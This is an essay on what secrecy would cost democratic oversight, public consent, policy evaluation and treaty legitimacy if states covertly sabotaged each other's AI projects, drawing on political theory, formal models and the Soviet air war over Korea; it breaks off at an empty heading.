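# The costs to democratic accountability of a secret conflict between states over AI

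## What a secret conflict over AI would be, and what secrecy could cost

A secret conflict over AI is a series of hostile acts by states against each other's AI projects that at least one government hides from its own public. States have sabotaged rival weapons programmes before, and some strategists expect them to do the same to advanced AI projects. The usual defence of secrecy is that it keeps a clash from growing into a wider war. But secrecy also takes the conflict out of democratic control. Legislators cannot oversee it, citizens cannot accept or refuse its risks, outsiders cannot judge whether the hostile acts work, and the public may not support a later agreement to end it.

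Suppose countries A and B are both democracies. A company in B is carrying out a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a large AI model. A's intelligence service disrupts the run, and the company loses much of the work. B's security service investigates and traces the damage to A. B's government protests privately to A's, but neither government tells its public. The company announces a delay, citing technical reasons. Both countries hold elections the next year, and no candidate mentions the attack, because the few who know of it are not allowed to discuss it.

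Sabotage is only one thing A might have done. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The paper arranges the possible acts as a ladder. Espionage, which gathers information about a project without damaging it, is at the bottom. Covert sabotage comes next, then open cyberattack, which disrupts a project visibly, then a physical strike on a data centre. Wider hostilities lie beyond that. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the competition to build advanced AI, notes that sabotage, cyberattacks and strikes would all risk military escalation.

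A secret conflict would consist mostly of espionage and covert sabotage, which the public may never learn about. A government could not hide a more violent attack, such as one that set a data centre on fire, but it could deny responsibility. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats deterrence as stable only if each side's readiness to attack is common knowledge, so that neither misreads the other's actions. Two governments could meet that condition through private channels without their citizens knowing.

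### Who knows what

In the case of A and B both governments stay silent. If only one of them did, different people would remain in the dark.

| | What A's public (the attacker's) knows | What B's public (the victim's) knows |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's government hides the attack | An accusation from B and a denial from its own leaders | That A attacked a company in B |
| Only B's government hides the attack | That its government acted against a foreign AI project | Only that a model is late, unless news arrives from A |
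| Both governments hide the attack | Nothing | Only that a model is late |

If only A's government hides the attack, B's citizens can argue about how to respond, but A's citizens have lost control over the officials who act for them. Those officials attacked B in their citizens' name and with their money, exposed them to retaliation, and do not have to answer for it.

In the less familiar reverse case, A's government tells its parliament about its attack on B, while B's government, ashamed of the breach or afraid of calls for revenge, insists there was a technical fault. B's citizens have no attack by their own government to control, but they do not know that their defences failed, so they cannot ask who was responsible or press for retaliation or restraint. This silence would probably not last, because journalists in B can read A's parliamentary debates.

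When both governments keep quiet, each depends on the other's silence. This is tacit collusion, or unspoken cooperation between rivals to keep each other's hostile acts from the public. The political scientist Austin Carson, whose theory of secret war is the main academic source for the idea, compared it to a theatre in an interview with E-International Relations, *Austin Carson* (2019). The rival government is a fellow actor who sees what happens backstage, while the domestic audience usually sees only the stage. B's government may therefore know more about what A's intelligence service does than A's own parliament does. States ordinarily justify secrets by the need to keep them from an enemy. A can't justify its silence that way when B already knows, and has to point to the risk of escalation instead.

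(If B never detects the attack, there is no collusion, and A's secrecy is of the ordinary operational kind.)

Escalation is the growth of a conflict in violence, scope or number of parties, whether or not anyone intended it. Secrecy should limit escalation in two ways, according to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, Winter-Levy's (2019) review of Carson's book. It shields leaders from the hawkish domestic pressure for a harder response that a public attack would create. And a state that hides what it has done or suffered shows its rival that it wants to keep the conflict small.

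Leaders can also use secrecy to escape dovish pressure, the domestic demand for restraint. John Schuessler pointed to research on this less attractive use in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a set of scholarly reviews with a reply by Carson. A's government might hide its attack because B's public would want revenge, or because A's own public would have forbidden the attack. Much of the case for oversight is that citizens cannot tell which motive is at work. Carson replied that the two uses of secrecy are compatible and that democratic leaders may feel both kinds of pressure.

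### Covert, clandestine and nominally covert acts

Covert action is an operation whose sponsor intends to keep its role unacknowledged. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2022), a guide for members of the US Congress, gives the US legal definition as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role will be neither apparent nor publicly acknowledged. The attack in the hypothetical case is covert in this sense because A's government intends never to admit it.

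A clandestine operation is one that a government hides while it runs but is willing to acknowledge afterwards. The intrusion would have been clandestine if A's leaders had concealed it until the training run failed and then announced it as a warning to B. American military doctrine uses slightly different definitions, under which an operation is clandestine if the activity itself is concealed and covert if the sponsor's identity is concealed, so a single cyber operation can be both. Real events do not always fit these categories. The Congressional Research Service counts the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a covert action, although the United States has publicly acknowledged it.

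An act is nominally covert when its sponsor denies it despite public evidence of the sponsor's responsibility. If B published convincing forensic evidence and A kept denying responsibility, the attack would become nominally covert. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, call this "implausible deniability" and argue that it is common. Their examples include the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961 and Russia's initial denial that it had intervened in Ukraine in 2014. They add that some operations have surely never become public.

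A denial that convinces few people can still protect a government. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) describes the general view that states use deniability to limit their international accountability. Cormac and Aldrich stress that unacknowledged action lets leaders avoid constitutional accountability at home for risky operations. A covert operation is meant to prevent accountability, while a clandestine one delays it. Citizens may know the facts of a nominally covert act, but a minister who denies that anything happened cannot sensibly debate whether it was wise.

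### The four losses

Legislative oversight is the power of elected representatives to learn of, question, fund or stop what the executive does. In the hypothetical case, A's parliament votes on next year's budget for the intelligence service without knowing that the service has attacked a company abroad. The loss of oversight can be partial. If A's leader briefs two committee chairs who may not tell anyone else, someone outside the executive knows about the attack, but the chairs cannot hold an open hearing or gather the votes to cut off the money.

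In the United States, the legal category of a secret operation affects when Congress learns of it. A covert action generally requires a written presidential finding and advance notice to the intelligence committees, whereas the armed services committees generally learn of secret military operations after they have begun. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that an AI-driven cyber operation under military command does not automatically come under the covert-action rules, but acknowledges that lawyers dispute where the boundary between the two categories lies.

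Public consent to risk is citizens' chance to accept or refuse a policy's dangers through elections and open debate. It does not require a vote on every operation. Suppose A secretly attacks B, and B retaliates against a data centre in A, cutting off power to a nearby town. The townspeople have suffered the consequences of a policy that no candidate put to them. Even perfect oversight would not have given them a choice, since a fully briefed committee could have approved A's attack without voters knowing about it.

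Secrecy may still be objectionable even if voters would have agreed to the conflict. Jessica Weeks observed in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable that people who learn of a hidden intervention may feel that their leader subverted checks and balances, even if they support the intervention. Winter-Levy asks how we should judge democratic leaders who deceive the public out of a reasonable desire to avoid a wider war, and leaves the question open. The question is hard because the danger the public did not consent to may be smaller than the danger that secrecy averted.

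Honest evaluation of strategy means that people who did not design a policy can check whether it worked and press for a change if it did not. Secrecy prevents that check here, so both countries base policy on false information. The officials in A who ordered the sabotage report that it set B back by a year. B's company actually recovered in two months, but nobody outside the service can correct them. Analysts in B, unaware of the sabotage, blame the model's delay on weak engineers and recommend hiring, when the company needed better security.

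In his reply to the reviewers, Carson wrote that if his findings about secrecy in war are right, datasets widely used by scholars of armed conflict have misrecorded who fought, when, and with what consequences.

Disclosure can repair some of this later. Retrospective accountability, the judging of officials after the event, has to wait until the secret facts are released. American intelligence documents on Soviet pilots in the Korean War stayed classified for about half a century, by Winter-Levy's account. After that long, a historian could still correct the estimate of how long A's sabotage delayed B, but the officials would be dead and the model long obsolete. Disclosure also cannot secure the public's consent to a risk it has already run.

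Later agreements need legitimacy, meaning that legislatures and citizens accept a settlement as honestly explained and properly made, and so are willing to ratify it, fund it and hold their government to it. Suppose A and B agree to stop sabotaging each other and to allow inspections of each other's data centres. A's parliament must then admit foreign inspectors to guard against a danger it has never heard of. A's leaders can't explain the danger without revealing the sabotage, but if they don't explain it, the treaty looks like a concession for nothing, and a leak during ratification could defeat it.

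An agreement also needs people who will notice a breach. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is a public promise, which binds a government because audiences at home and abroad can punish it for breaking its word. Secrecy weakens this method because citizens cannot punish hostile acts they cannot see. Patell and Guest doubt, however, that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain by it. If they are right, secrecy would do less to weaken an agreement than it otherwise would.

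A state can suffer these four losses only if it has institutions that hold its government to account. If B were an autocracy, its citizens would have had little oversight to lose, and its rulers could keep A's secret with little harm to themselves. A democratic government's standing with its own voters might then depend on whether a foreign government that owes its own public no explanation keeps the secret.

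### Why the evidence is indirect

No government has declassified a record of a sustained secret conflict over AI, and public reports of hostile acts around AI concern separate incidents. Most of what one can say about such a conflict is inferred from nuclear programmes, proxy wars, cyber operations, law and experiments on public opinion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the history of sabotage between states among its open questions. It cites precedents such as American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, but warns that much of the information is probably classified and that researchers without access may not get far.

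The surviving record is also uneven. In the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Dan Reiter noted that states that want secrecy often conceal or destroy the files, and that evidence may be thinnest for operations that are recent, small or run by authoritarian governments. An attack on an AI project could easily be all three. This creates selection bias, because the cases we can see differ from those we cannot, and the direction of the error is hard to determine. The visible cases may understate the benefit of secrecy because they leave out operations that stayed hidden and prevented a war, or understate its cost because they leave out operations that stayed hidden and achieved nothing.

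Even good evidence from other fields may not apply to a secret conflict over AI. Carson built his theory for limited wars already under way, and told E-International Relations that secrecy in peacetime covert action often has other motives. An attack on a training run would most likely come in peacetime, and its target would often be a private company whose engineers know that something went wrong. The stakes may also differ. Schuessler suggested that great powers fought secretly in places such as Korea and Afghanistan because they could accept losing there, and he doubted that they would show the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats a rival's vastly more powerful AI as a threat to national survival. A government that believed this might care much less about keeping the conflict small.

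## Arguments from political theory and simple models

### Publicity and consent

The best-known argument that secrecy defeats consent comes from Immanuel Kant. Under the publicity test he proposed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if the principle behind it could succeed only while hidden. If a government has to hide its principle because the people affected would resist it, Kant took this as a sign that the principle wrongs them. A principle that passes the test may still be unjust, because a very powerful state can announce a wrong and carry it out anyway.

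A's attack on the company in B fails the test. A's principle was roughly to sabotage foreign AI companies that threatened to overtake its own, and to deny having done so. If A had announced this, B's companies would have guarded their data centres better, and voters in both countries might have objected. But a strict reading of the test would also condemn much ordinary government, since police forces can't publish the names of their informants. The natural answer is that the police do publish the principle that they use informants, and hide only the names.

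In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) argued that officials may keep particular facts secret if citizens can openly debate the rules that allow them to do so, a condition he called second-order publicity. *Deep Secrecy*, a legal study of state secrets by Pozen (2010), gives the American rules for classifying documents as an example. A published executive order sets out the rules, so citizens know how a document becomes secret even though they can't read it.

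This approach depends on a distinction between hiding a policy's details and hiding that the policy exists. Thompson drew this distinction in an earlier book with Amy Gutmann, using terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is shallow if citizens know that officials are withholding something but not what it is. It is deep if citizens do not know there is anything to ask about. Universiteit Leiden's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026) recounts that the British government refused to release the minutes of Cabinet meetings on military action in Iraq, on the ground that effective Cabinet government required secrecy. This secret was shallow because the public knew that ministers had met, so people could demand the minutes and criticise the refusal. A's sabotage is a deep secret, because A's voters have no reason to ask about it.

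Pozen treats the depth of a secret as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of it, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. If A's intelligence service had told a few justice ministry lawyers about the planned attack, the secret would have been only slightly less deep, but the lawyers might have objected that the attack was illegal. Telling them afterwards would have been much less useful, because nobody could have stopped the attack by then.

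Deep secrecy obstructs even retrospective accountability, because someone has to start the process, such as a journalist who requests a document or a legislator who calls for an inquiry. Unlike shallow secrets, deep ones do not prompt such requests, so A's officials could leave office or destroy the files before anyone thought to ask. A law that released all files after a fixed period would remove the need for a request, but it would work only if the files survived.

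Leaks are the other exception. Pozen suggests that deep secrets may be especially likely to leak, since an unhappy insider has few colleagues to appeal to. He cites Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who told the *New York Times* about a secret American surveillance programme. Accountability then depends on whether an insider happens to object strongly enough to leak.

### Consent in advance

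The strongest reply is that citizens can consent beforehand to rules that permit secrets. Rahul Sagar (2013) recounts in *Secrets and Leaks* that defenders of the English Commonwealth, the republic that followed the execution of Charles I, proposed that the people's representatives appoint small councils to handle secret business. Similarly, A's parliament could pass a law allowing the intelligence service to disrupt foreign AI projects under stated conditions. Voters who supported the law would have accepted the kind of risk involved without knowing about any particular attack.

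Such a law would fit MAIM fairly well, because a state that wants its rivals to know it is ready to sabotage them can hardly claim that it must hide the policy from its own legislature.

But consent in advance covers only what citizens could reasonably have expected. Gutmann and Thompson discuss the American government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. Americans knew that the government was fighting a war and would keep some of its methods secret. Pozen argues that this knowledge gave them no effective notice of the experiments, because the technology was so new and the use of human subjects so shocking. A's citizens might likewise expect their government to spy on B but not to destroy a private company's work in peacetime. A law that merely told the service to protect the country from foreign AI would secure very little consent, because nearly anything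 could count as expected under a rule that vague.

Thompson conceded that some policies work only if even their outlines are secret. Pozen notes that Thompson gave no examples, and supplies two: a plot to assassinate a foreign leader, and the early response to an unknown virus, when a public warning might cause needless panic. Tacit collusion between A and B may be a third. If A's parliament had openly debated a sabotage law, every delay to an AI model in B would cast suspicion on A. B's opposition would ask whether there had been an attack, and B's government would have to lie or face demands for revenge. Secrecy's defenders care most about controlling escalation, which is therefore a reason to prefer deep secrecy to the shallow kind that citizens could authorise.

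Pozen objects that this defence lets the people who keep the secret decide which outcome is best. A's officials decide that avoiding calls for revenge matters more than the public's chance to forbid the sabotage. They are also the people disclosure would embarrass. A law requiring the service to reveal each attack after, say, five years would partly answer the objection, because voters would know that attacks might be under way and when they could judge them. But B's government would also know that the attack would be revealed, and might be less willing to keep quiet about it.

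B's citizens could not consent through A's law. B's government is hiding an attack on its own territory, and would need its own published rule allowing it to do that. Pozen observes that a government owes foreigners less disclosure than it owes its citizens, even when its acts harm the foreigners more. On that view, B's citizens have a complaint against A for the damage, but their main complaint about the secrecy is against their own leaders.

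### The overseer's secrets

Someone would still have to check that officials obeyed the rules. Sagar argues that every candidate for this job raises the original problem again. As Manosevitz explains in a review of Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* in the CIA's journal, judges are poorly placed to estimate how much harm a disclosure would do, and legislators depend on the executive for the information they are meant to check.

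In a 2013 post about the book, Sagar gave three reasons to doubt that an independent regulator of secrets would solve this. First, to decide whether a president may withhold something from Congress, the regulator would have to know whether the president was concealing wrongdoing or, for instance, protecting a delicate negotiation from a talkative committee member. An outsider would rarely know enough to tell. Second, the decision has no objective answer, since one regulator may care more about public participation and another about security. Third, political factions would try to capture such a powerful office, and citizens could not tell whether they had succeeded, because the regulator would have to work in secret. Sagar pointed to the secret American court that had approved surveillance by the National Security Agency. When Edward Snowden revealed the surveillance in 2013, critics began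 to question the court as well.

In A, a regulator would hear that the attack must stay hidden because B's public would demand revenge. The regulator would probably have to rely on the intelligence service's own estimate of that danger.

Sagar concludes that unauthorised disclosures are the main way citizens and lawmakers learn of hidden wrongdoing. Aftergood's (2014) review of *Secrets and Leaks* lists the conditions under which Sagar would consider a leak justified. It should reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety and disclose as little as possible. The leaker should also act openly, unless the wrongdoing is gross.

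An official who leaked A's attack might fail two of these conditions. If A's law permitted the sabotage, there might be no abuse to reveal, and the leak could start the escalation that secrecy was meant to prevent. Sagar's remedy therefore suits hidden crimes better than lawful policies that voters never had the chance to reject.

Aftergood, who worked for many years on reforming American secrecy, thinks Sagar gives up on oversight too soon. Between 1996 and 2012, an appeals panel inside the American executive overturned agencies' classification decisions completely in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly in another 41%. So even an overseer within the executive will sometimes rule against its agencies. But the panel hears appeals about documents that someone has already asked to see, so its record is evidence about shallow secrets and not about secrets like the sabotage, because nobody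 in A would know to ask for that file.

### When safer incidents make war more likely

Secrecy may lead governments to commit more hostile acts, even if it makes each one less likely to cause a war. Carson told E-International Relations that collusion in secrecy probably creates "something of a moral hazard", because a state that does not expect exposure may be more willing to intervene. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when shielded from their consequences.

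Here is an example of how this could happen, with invented numbers. Suppose that A would attack B's AI projects twice if it had to act openly, and that each attack would have a 5% chance of escalating into war. The overall risk of war would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Now suppose that A can act in secret, and that each attack has only a 2% chance of escalating but A attacks six times. The overall risk rises to 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11.4%, even though each attack is less than half as likely to escalate.

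The break-even is the number of hidden attacks, *n*, at which the two risks are equal:

0.98ⁿ = 0.9025, so *n* = ln 0.9025 / ln 0.98 ≈ 5.08

Five hidden attacks carry a 9.6% risk of war, slightly less than the two open attacks, but six carry a higher risk than the open ones. When the risks are small, secrecy makes war less likely only if it cuts the risk per attack by a larger factor than it raises the number of attacks. Here it cuts the risk per attack by a factor of 2.5 but triples the number of attacks, so war becomes more likely.

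This calculation treats the attacks as independent, so the chance that one causes war is the same whether or not earlier ones did. But the danger may depend mostly on what B's government is like. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B's leaders are hot-headed, in which case each open attack has a 50% chance of causing war and each hidden one 20%, and that otherwise no attack causes war. The average risks per attack are still 5% and 2%, but two open attacks now carry an overall risk of 7.5% and six hidden ones 7.4%, so secrecy is very slightly safer. Dependence can also make secrecy riskier. If B's grievances accumulate, and the risk rises by half a percentage point with each hidden attack, from 2% for the first to 4.5% for the sixth, the six attacks carry an overall risk of 18%.

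Secrecy looks worse once the risk of exposure is included. Suppose the 2% applies only to attacks that stay hidden, that one attack in ten comes to light, and that an exposed attack has a 12% chance of causing war because B's public is angry about the deception as well as the damage. The average risk per attack rises to 3%, and six attacks carry a 16.7% risk of war. Even four secret attacks would be more likely to cause war than two open ones.

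Wars caused by hidden attacks may also differ in severity from those caused by open ones. With the original numbers, six hidden attacks would do less expected harm than two open ones if the wars they caused were, on average, less than about 85% as destructive. That is possible if secrecy helps leaders contain a war once it begins. But a government that feels safe from exposure might also choose more damaging targets.

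None of this proves that secrecy would multiply attacks. Carson pointed out that exposure is not the only consequence an attacker faces, and B could retaliate in secret, which might discourage A from trying again. Still, a defender of secrecy has to show that the number of attacks would not rise too far, and voters cannot check this. If they had accepted a sabotage law believing that the service would use it twice, they could not find out that it had used it six times.

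### Cover stories

The public may suspect covert action even if nobody leaks it. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2026) uses a formal model to study how governments deal with this suspicion. A leader wants some outcome abroad and can pursue it through a public measure, a covert operation, both or neither. Scrupulous leaders never use covert action, and unscrupulous ones use it when it benefits them on balance. The public does not know which kind of leader it has, but initially thinks its leader is probably scrupulous. It sees any public measure and whether the outcome occurs, and it sometimes finds direct evidence of a covert operation. It then rewards the leader if it still thinks the leader is probably scrupulous, and otherwise punishes the leader, for example by voting for someone else.

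A success with no visible cause is a problem for the leader, because the public may suspect a covert operation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the public starts out 70% confident that its leader is scrupulous. The outcome occurs by luck 10% of the time, a covert operation achieves it 70% of the time, and the public discovers one operation in ten. The outcome then occurs, but the leader has taken no public measure and nobody has discovered an operation. The probability that the leader is scrupulous and the outcome occurred by luck is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If an unscrupulous leader would certainly have acted covertly, the probability that the leader is unscrupulous and the operation succeeded undiscovered is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.189. The public's confidence in its leader falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.189), or 27%, and it punishes the leader on circumstantial evidence alone.

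If the public had been able to discover 95% of operations, finding no evidence would have reassured it, and its confidence would have risen to 87%.

An unscrupulous leader can escape suspicion by pairing a covert operation with a public measure that the leader does not expect to work. Suppose the measure succeeds 80% of the time in half of all situations and is useless in the rest, and only the leader knows which situation applies. Scrupulous leaders take the measure only where it is useful, while unscrupulous leaders always take it and add a covert operation where it is useless. After a success with no evidence of covert action, the public is now about 56% confident that its leader is scrupulous, and it does not punish the leader.

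In the model, leaders' choices depend on how likely a covert operation is to be exposed. If exposure is likely enough, even unscrupulous leaders avoid covert action. If it is moderately likely, they sometimes act covertly without a cover story. If it is unlikely, they sometimes stage public measures to explain their covert successes. Joseph and Malis illustrate this with the CIA's overthrow of President Jacobo Arbenz of Guatemala in 1954. They argue that Eisenhower's officials took ineffective public measures partly so that people would credit those measures with the result.

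Secrecy prevents the public from evaluating the hidden policy and, worse, can mislead it about policies that are public. Suppose A announces export controls on computer chips, which its own experts expect to be useless, and then secretly sabotages B's training run. When B's model is late, analysts in A conclude that the export controls worked. Parliament then extends the controls, and A's allies copy them.

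But the model may not fit AI sabotage well. It requires the public to notice the success, and AI companies often delay releases for ordinary reasons, so A's public might see nothing to explain. The model also assumes that the public never finds false evidence of covert action, but a real AI rivalry would probably produce many false accusations. And it assumes that the public disapproves of covert action, which survey experiments could test. If most voters in A would applaud the sabotage, A's leader has less reason to invent another explanation.

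Even where the model applies, a cover story is hard to identify from outside. Joseph and Malis note that a government may turn to covert action only after public measures have failed, or may use both because it expects both to help. To tell these cases apart, a historian needs to know what officials privately believed when they chose the public measure.

### Managers who choose not to know

Leaders in the cover-story model know what they have done, whereas *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) examines officials who arrange not to know. Its model has a researcher and a manager in a government agency. The researcher has an idea for a new device or technique that needs a controversial pilot test. If the pilot goes well, the manager decides whether to put the idea into use. Each step does political damage, most of it to whoever authorises that step. The other person suffers a smaller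 share for working at the same agency.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pilot costs 3 and has a 40% chance of success. If it succeeds, using the idea brings a benefit of 10 and costs 4. A bystander bears a quarter of any cost.

- If the manager authorises the pilot openly, the expected result for the manager is 0.4 × (10 − 4) − 3 = −0.6, so the manager refuses.
- If the researcher runs the pilot secretly, the researcher pays for the pilot but only a quarter of the later cost. The expected result for the researcher is 0.4 × (10 − 1) − 3 = +0.6, so the researcher goes ahead.
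- A manager who does not know about the pilot pays only a quarter of its cost, and can expect 0.4 × (10 − 4) − 0.75 = +1.65.

The manager therefore does better by not inspecting, because an inspection would reveal a pilot that the manager would have to shut down, leaving a payoff of zero. In the model, this holds even when inspection is free and perfectly accurate, and even when the researcher and the manager have the same preferences. This is surprising because weak supervision is usually explained by how difficult or expensive it is to watch subordinates.

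Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the model with MKULTRA, the CIA's search for methods of mind control. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, gave the chemist Sidney Gottlieb's team $300,000 without the usual financial controls. The team secretly gave people LSD without their consent. One of them, an Army employee named Frank Olson, died in a fall from a hotel window. An internal investigation then criticised the team but did not audit the wider programme. Gottlieb later destroyed files on the verbal order of Richard Helms, who was by then the director.

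Their other case is more favorable to secrecy. Air Force leaders would not properly fund research on a reconnaissance satellite, so its supporters planned to restart the work secretly under the CIA. The project became CORONA, the first such American satellite.

A legislature may also prefer not to investigate. In an extension of the model, Congress decides how much to blame managers who did not know. It may keep the blame low because it wants the inventions, or because closer supervision would help foreign spies learn about them.

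If A's service developed its sabotage tools in this way, oversight would fail earlier than Sagar supposes. A's intelligence chief could truthfully tell a committee that nobody had reported any test on a civilian data centre. To learn whether one had taken place, the committee would have to know that the technical staff existed and then question them.

Evaluation would also depend on the staff's honesty, since only they would see the pilot's results. Joseph and Poznansky find that managers can trust secret reports only from "unscrupulous patriots", people who do not mind the methods but care deeply about whether the project serves the country. They cite Gottlieb because he eventually reported that the drugs were too unpredictable to use. He did so after nearly a decade of experiments, and an outside reviewer might have reached the same conclusion much sooner.

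The model assumes that a pilot can stay small and separate from the decision to use the idea. This may hold for a tool tested on A's own computers. But a test on a real company in B is already an attack, and B might retaliate before A's intelligence chief had approved anything. The chief could not then count on suffering only as much harm as a bystander. The result also depends on the public excusing managers who did not know what their staff were doing. If voters or courts held managers fully responsible for their staff's actions, managers would have a strong reason to inspect.

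The historical support is also limited. Joseph and Poznansky acknowledge that Gottlieb never explained why he kept the most controversial details from his managers, so they infer his reasons from the circumstances and from what other officials said later.

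## Historical cases of secret war

### Carson's theory and its test

Historians can sometimes check whether leaders kept a war secret to avoid escalation, because governments have since released some of the records. The most developed attempt is Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018), a study of covert military intervention, in which an outside power secretly helps one side in an ongoing war.

Carson argues that since the First World War, large wars have become unacceptably destructive, while leaders have less control over whether a small war becomes a large one. Secrecy restores some of that control by keeping hawks at home uninformed. It also reassures a rival that might mistake a limited move for the start of a larger one, because joining a war secretly shows that a government cares about the war, but not enough to join openly.

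In Carson's theory, a secret operation sends a signal to a rival only if the rival discovers it. Carson found rivals that discovered such operations and kept quiet. The two usual explanations for secrecy, surprising the enemy and getting around antiwar voters, can't fully account for this silence, because a rival would expose the operation to spoil the surprise or turn the voters against their leader. Winter-Levy singles out German records from the Spanish Civil War, in which Nazi officials tracked secret Soviet aid and adjusted Germany's own aid so as not to encourage hawks in France and Britain.

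Carson tested the theory on that war and on the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan (the Soviet war of the 1980s). Several outside powers intervened in each, which gave 16 interventions to compare. According to Schuessler's review in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, governments in 12 of these cases made the choice the theory predicts, and the documents suggest they made it for the predicted reasons.

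Twelve out of 16 is a good score, but Carson did not choose the cases at random. The theory covers only local wars that have attracted major powers without becoming large, and Carson's reply to the reviewers describes active combat as one of the most likely settings for secrecy. The method also requires wars for which governments have released secret memos. Arbitter (2020) noted in *Book Review*, in the *Small Wars Journal*, that such narrow criteria leave little room to rebut the argument. Even in a random sample, 12 out of 16 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from just under half to just over 90%.

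The score also concerns only why leaders chose secrecy. A leader can fear a wider war that would not have happened even without secrecy, so a high score is not evidence that secrecy prevented one.

### The air war over Korea

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By October an American-led United Nations force had pushed into North Korea, and China was preparing to send an army. Stalin had promised Mao that the Soviet Union would handle the air war, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* recounts that he drew back, partly because he feared giving the United States a pretext for a nuclear attack. He offered limited air support instead, and Soviet pilots flew their first combat missions over North Korea in early November.

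Estimates of the Soviet force's size vary. Schuessler, summarising Carson, gives 40,000 to 70,000 personnel over the whole war, in air combat and anti-aircraft roles. Korean War Educator, an online history of the war, gives a total of 72,000, including 5,000 pilots, with no more than 26,000 serving at any one time. The total is much higher than the peak because units rotated through.

During the Korean War, the Soviets painted North Korean or Chinese markings on their MiG-15 jets and ordered pilots to use only a few memorised foreign phrases on the radio. *Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble, 2019) retells a veteran's recollection that the radio rule held until the first real fight, when the pilots forgot their Chinese commands and mostly swore in Russian. Stalin also forbade flights behind enemy lines, where the other side might capture a pilot. The Soviet government told its public only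 that the dead had died on a "special mission".

The disguise did not fool the Americans for long, because their pilots could hear Russian on the radio. Air Force analysts who studied intercepted transmissions concluded that Soviet pilots had flown at least 75% of the MiG-15s in combat over North Korea between March and May 1952, and Chinese pilots only 10%. The U.S. State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea* reproduces the top-secret National Intelligence Estimate from that July, in which the intelligence agencies saw signs that Soviet pilots were so heavily involved that the UN and the Soviet Union were fighting a "de facto air war".

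Neither government told its public that American and Russian pilots were fighting each other, and the American side also gave a false account. A year into the air war, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, said that "Communist China has become one of the major air powers of the world". The Washington Times (2003) contrasts this with the accounts of his pilots, who knew they were fighting Russians.

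The Soviet role in the Korean air war leaked during the war, but both governments went on denying it. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Soviet Pilots over MiG Alley* calls the role an open secret, and Korean War Educator notes that an American reporter confirmed it in 1951. Thirty years later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (6)* still presented the story as a disclosure from an unnamed academic. Soviet veterans and archives confirmed it in the early 1990s, and about a decade later the United States declassified 1,300 intelligence documents showing that it had known all along.

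### What silence may have prevented

Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department during the war, later said that if officials had disclosed the facts, "the American public would demand retaliation", and the officials did not want war with the Soviets. The historian Kathryn Weathersby gave American RadioWorks the same explanation of Truman's silence. Preble quotes the diplomat John Davies, who took a similar view of the public at the time and wrote that Moscow surely knew it was playing with "the volatile fire of American democracy".

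A wider war was most likely to start over Manchuria, the Chinese region from which the Soviets flew. American rules allowed only limited pursuit of enemy aircraft that escaped there. If voters had known that Soviet pilots were killing Americans and then flying back to safety, many would probably have wanted the airfields bombed. *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement*, a US Army thesis (Lineer, 1993), argues that disclosure would most likely have forced Truman to seek a declaration of war against the Soviet Union. But Lineer was reconstructing how officials might have reasoned, and had no record of them doing so.

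Other evidence suggests that the danger was smaller. China intervened openly, under the thin pretence that its soldiers were volunteers, and had 680,000 troops in Korea by July 1952. Americans knew that Chinese soldiers were killing Americans, and General Douglas MacArthur publicly pressed to carry the war into China. Truman dismissed MacArthur and confined the war to Korea. Since he resisted that pressure, he might also have resisted demands to attack the Soviet Union, which, unlike China, had nuclear weapons.

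The two sides also kept to limits that did not depend entirely on secrecy. According to the July 1952 estimate, the Kremlin wanted to avoid a global war over Korea and probably did not think it could send its own pilots over UN-held territory without a grave risk of one. The pilots might therefore have stayed out of that territory even if both publics had known about them. But Stalin kept them away partly because their capture would have revealed the secret, so secrecy probably helped to maintain the limit.

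American analysts also thought Moscow almost certainly believed it could use its existing methods to commit more aircraft to North Korea and Manchuria without serious risk of a wider war. If the analysts were right, silence may have contained the war while making it less risky for the Soviets to fight, which is the moral hazard Carson acknowledged.

Preble doubts that the American public is as hawkish as the theory requires. His main example is Iran's support for insurgents in Iraq, which the Bush administration at first concealed and then publicised in 2007. Iran had contributed to the deaths of at least hundreds of American soldiers, yet the disclosure produced little demand for war with Iran. This is one of the few cases in which a government disclosed what it had concealed while the fighting was still going on. But Americans in 2007 were tired of a long war, and they might have reacted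 differently in 1951.

### What Congress and voters could not judge

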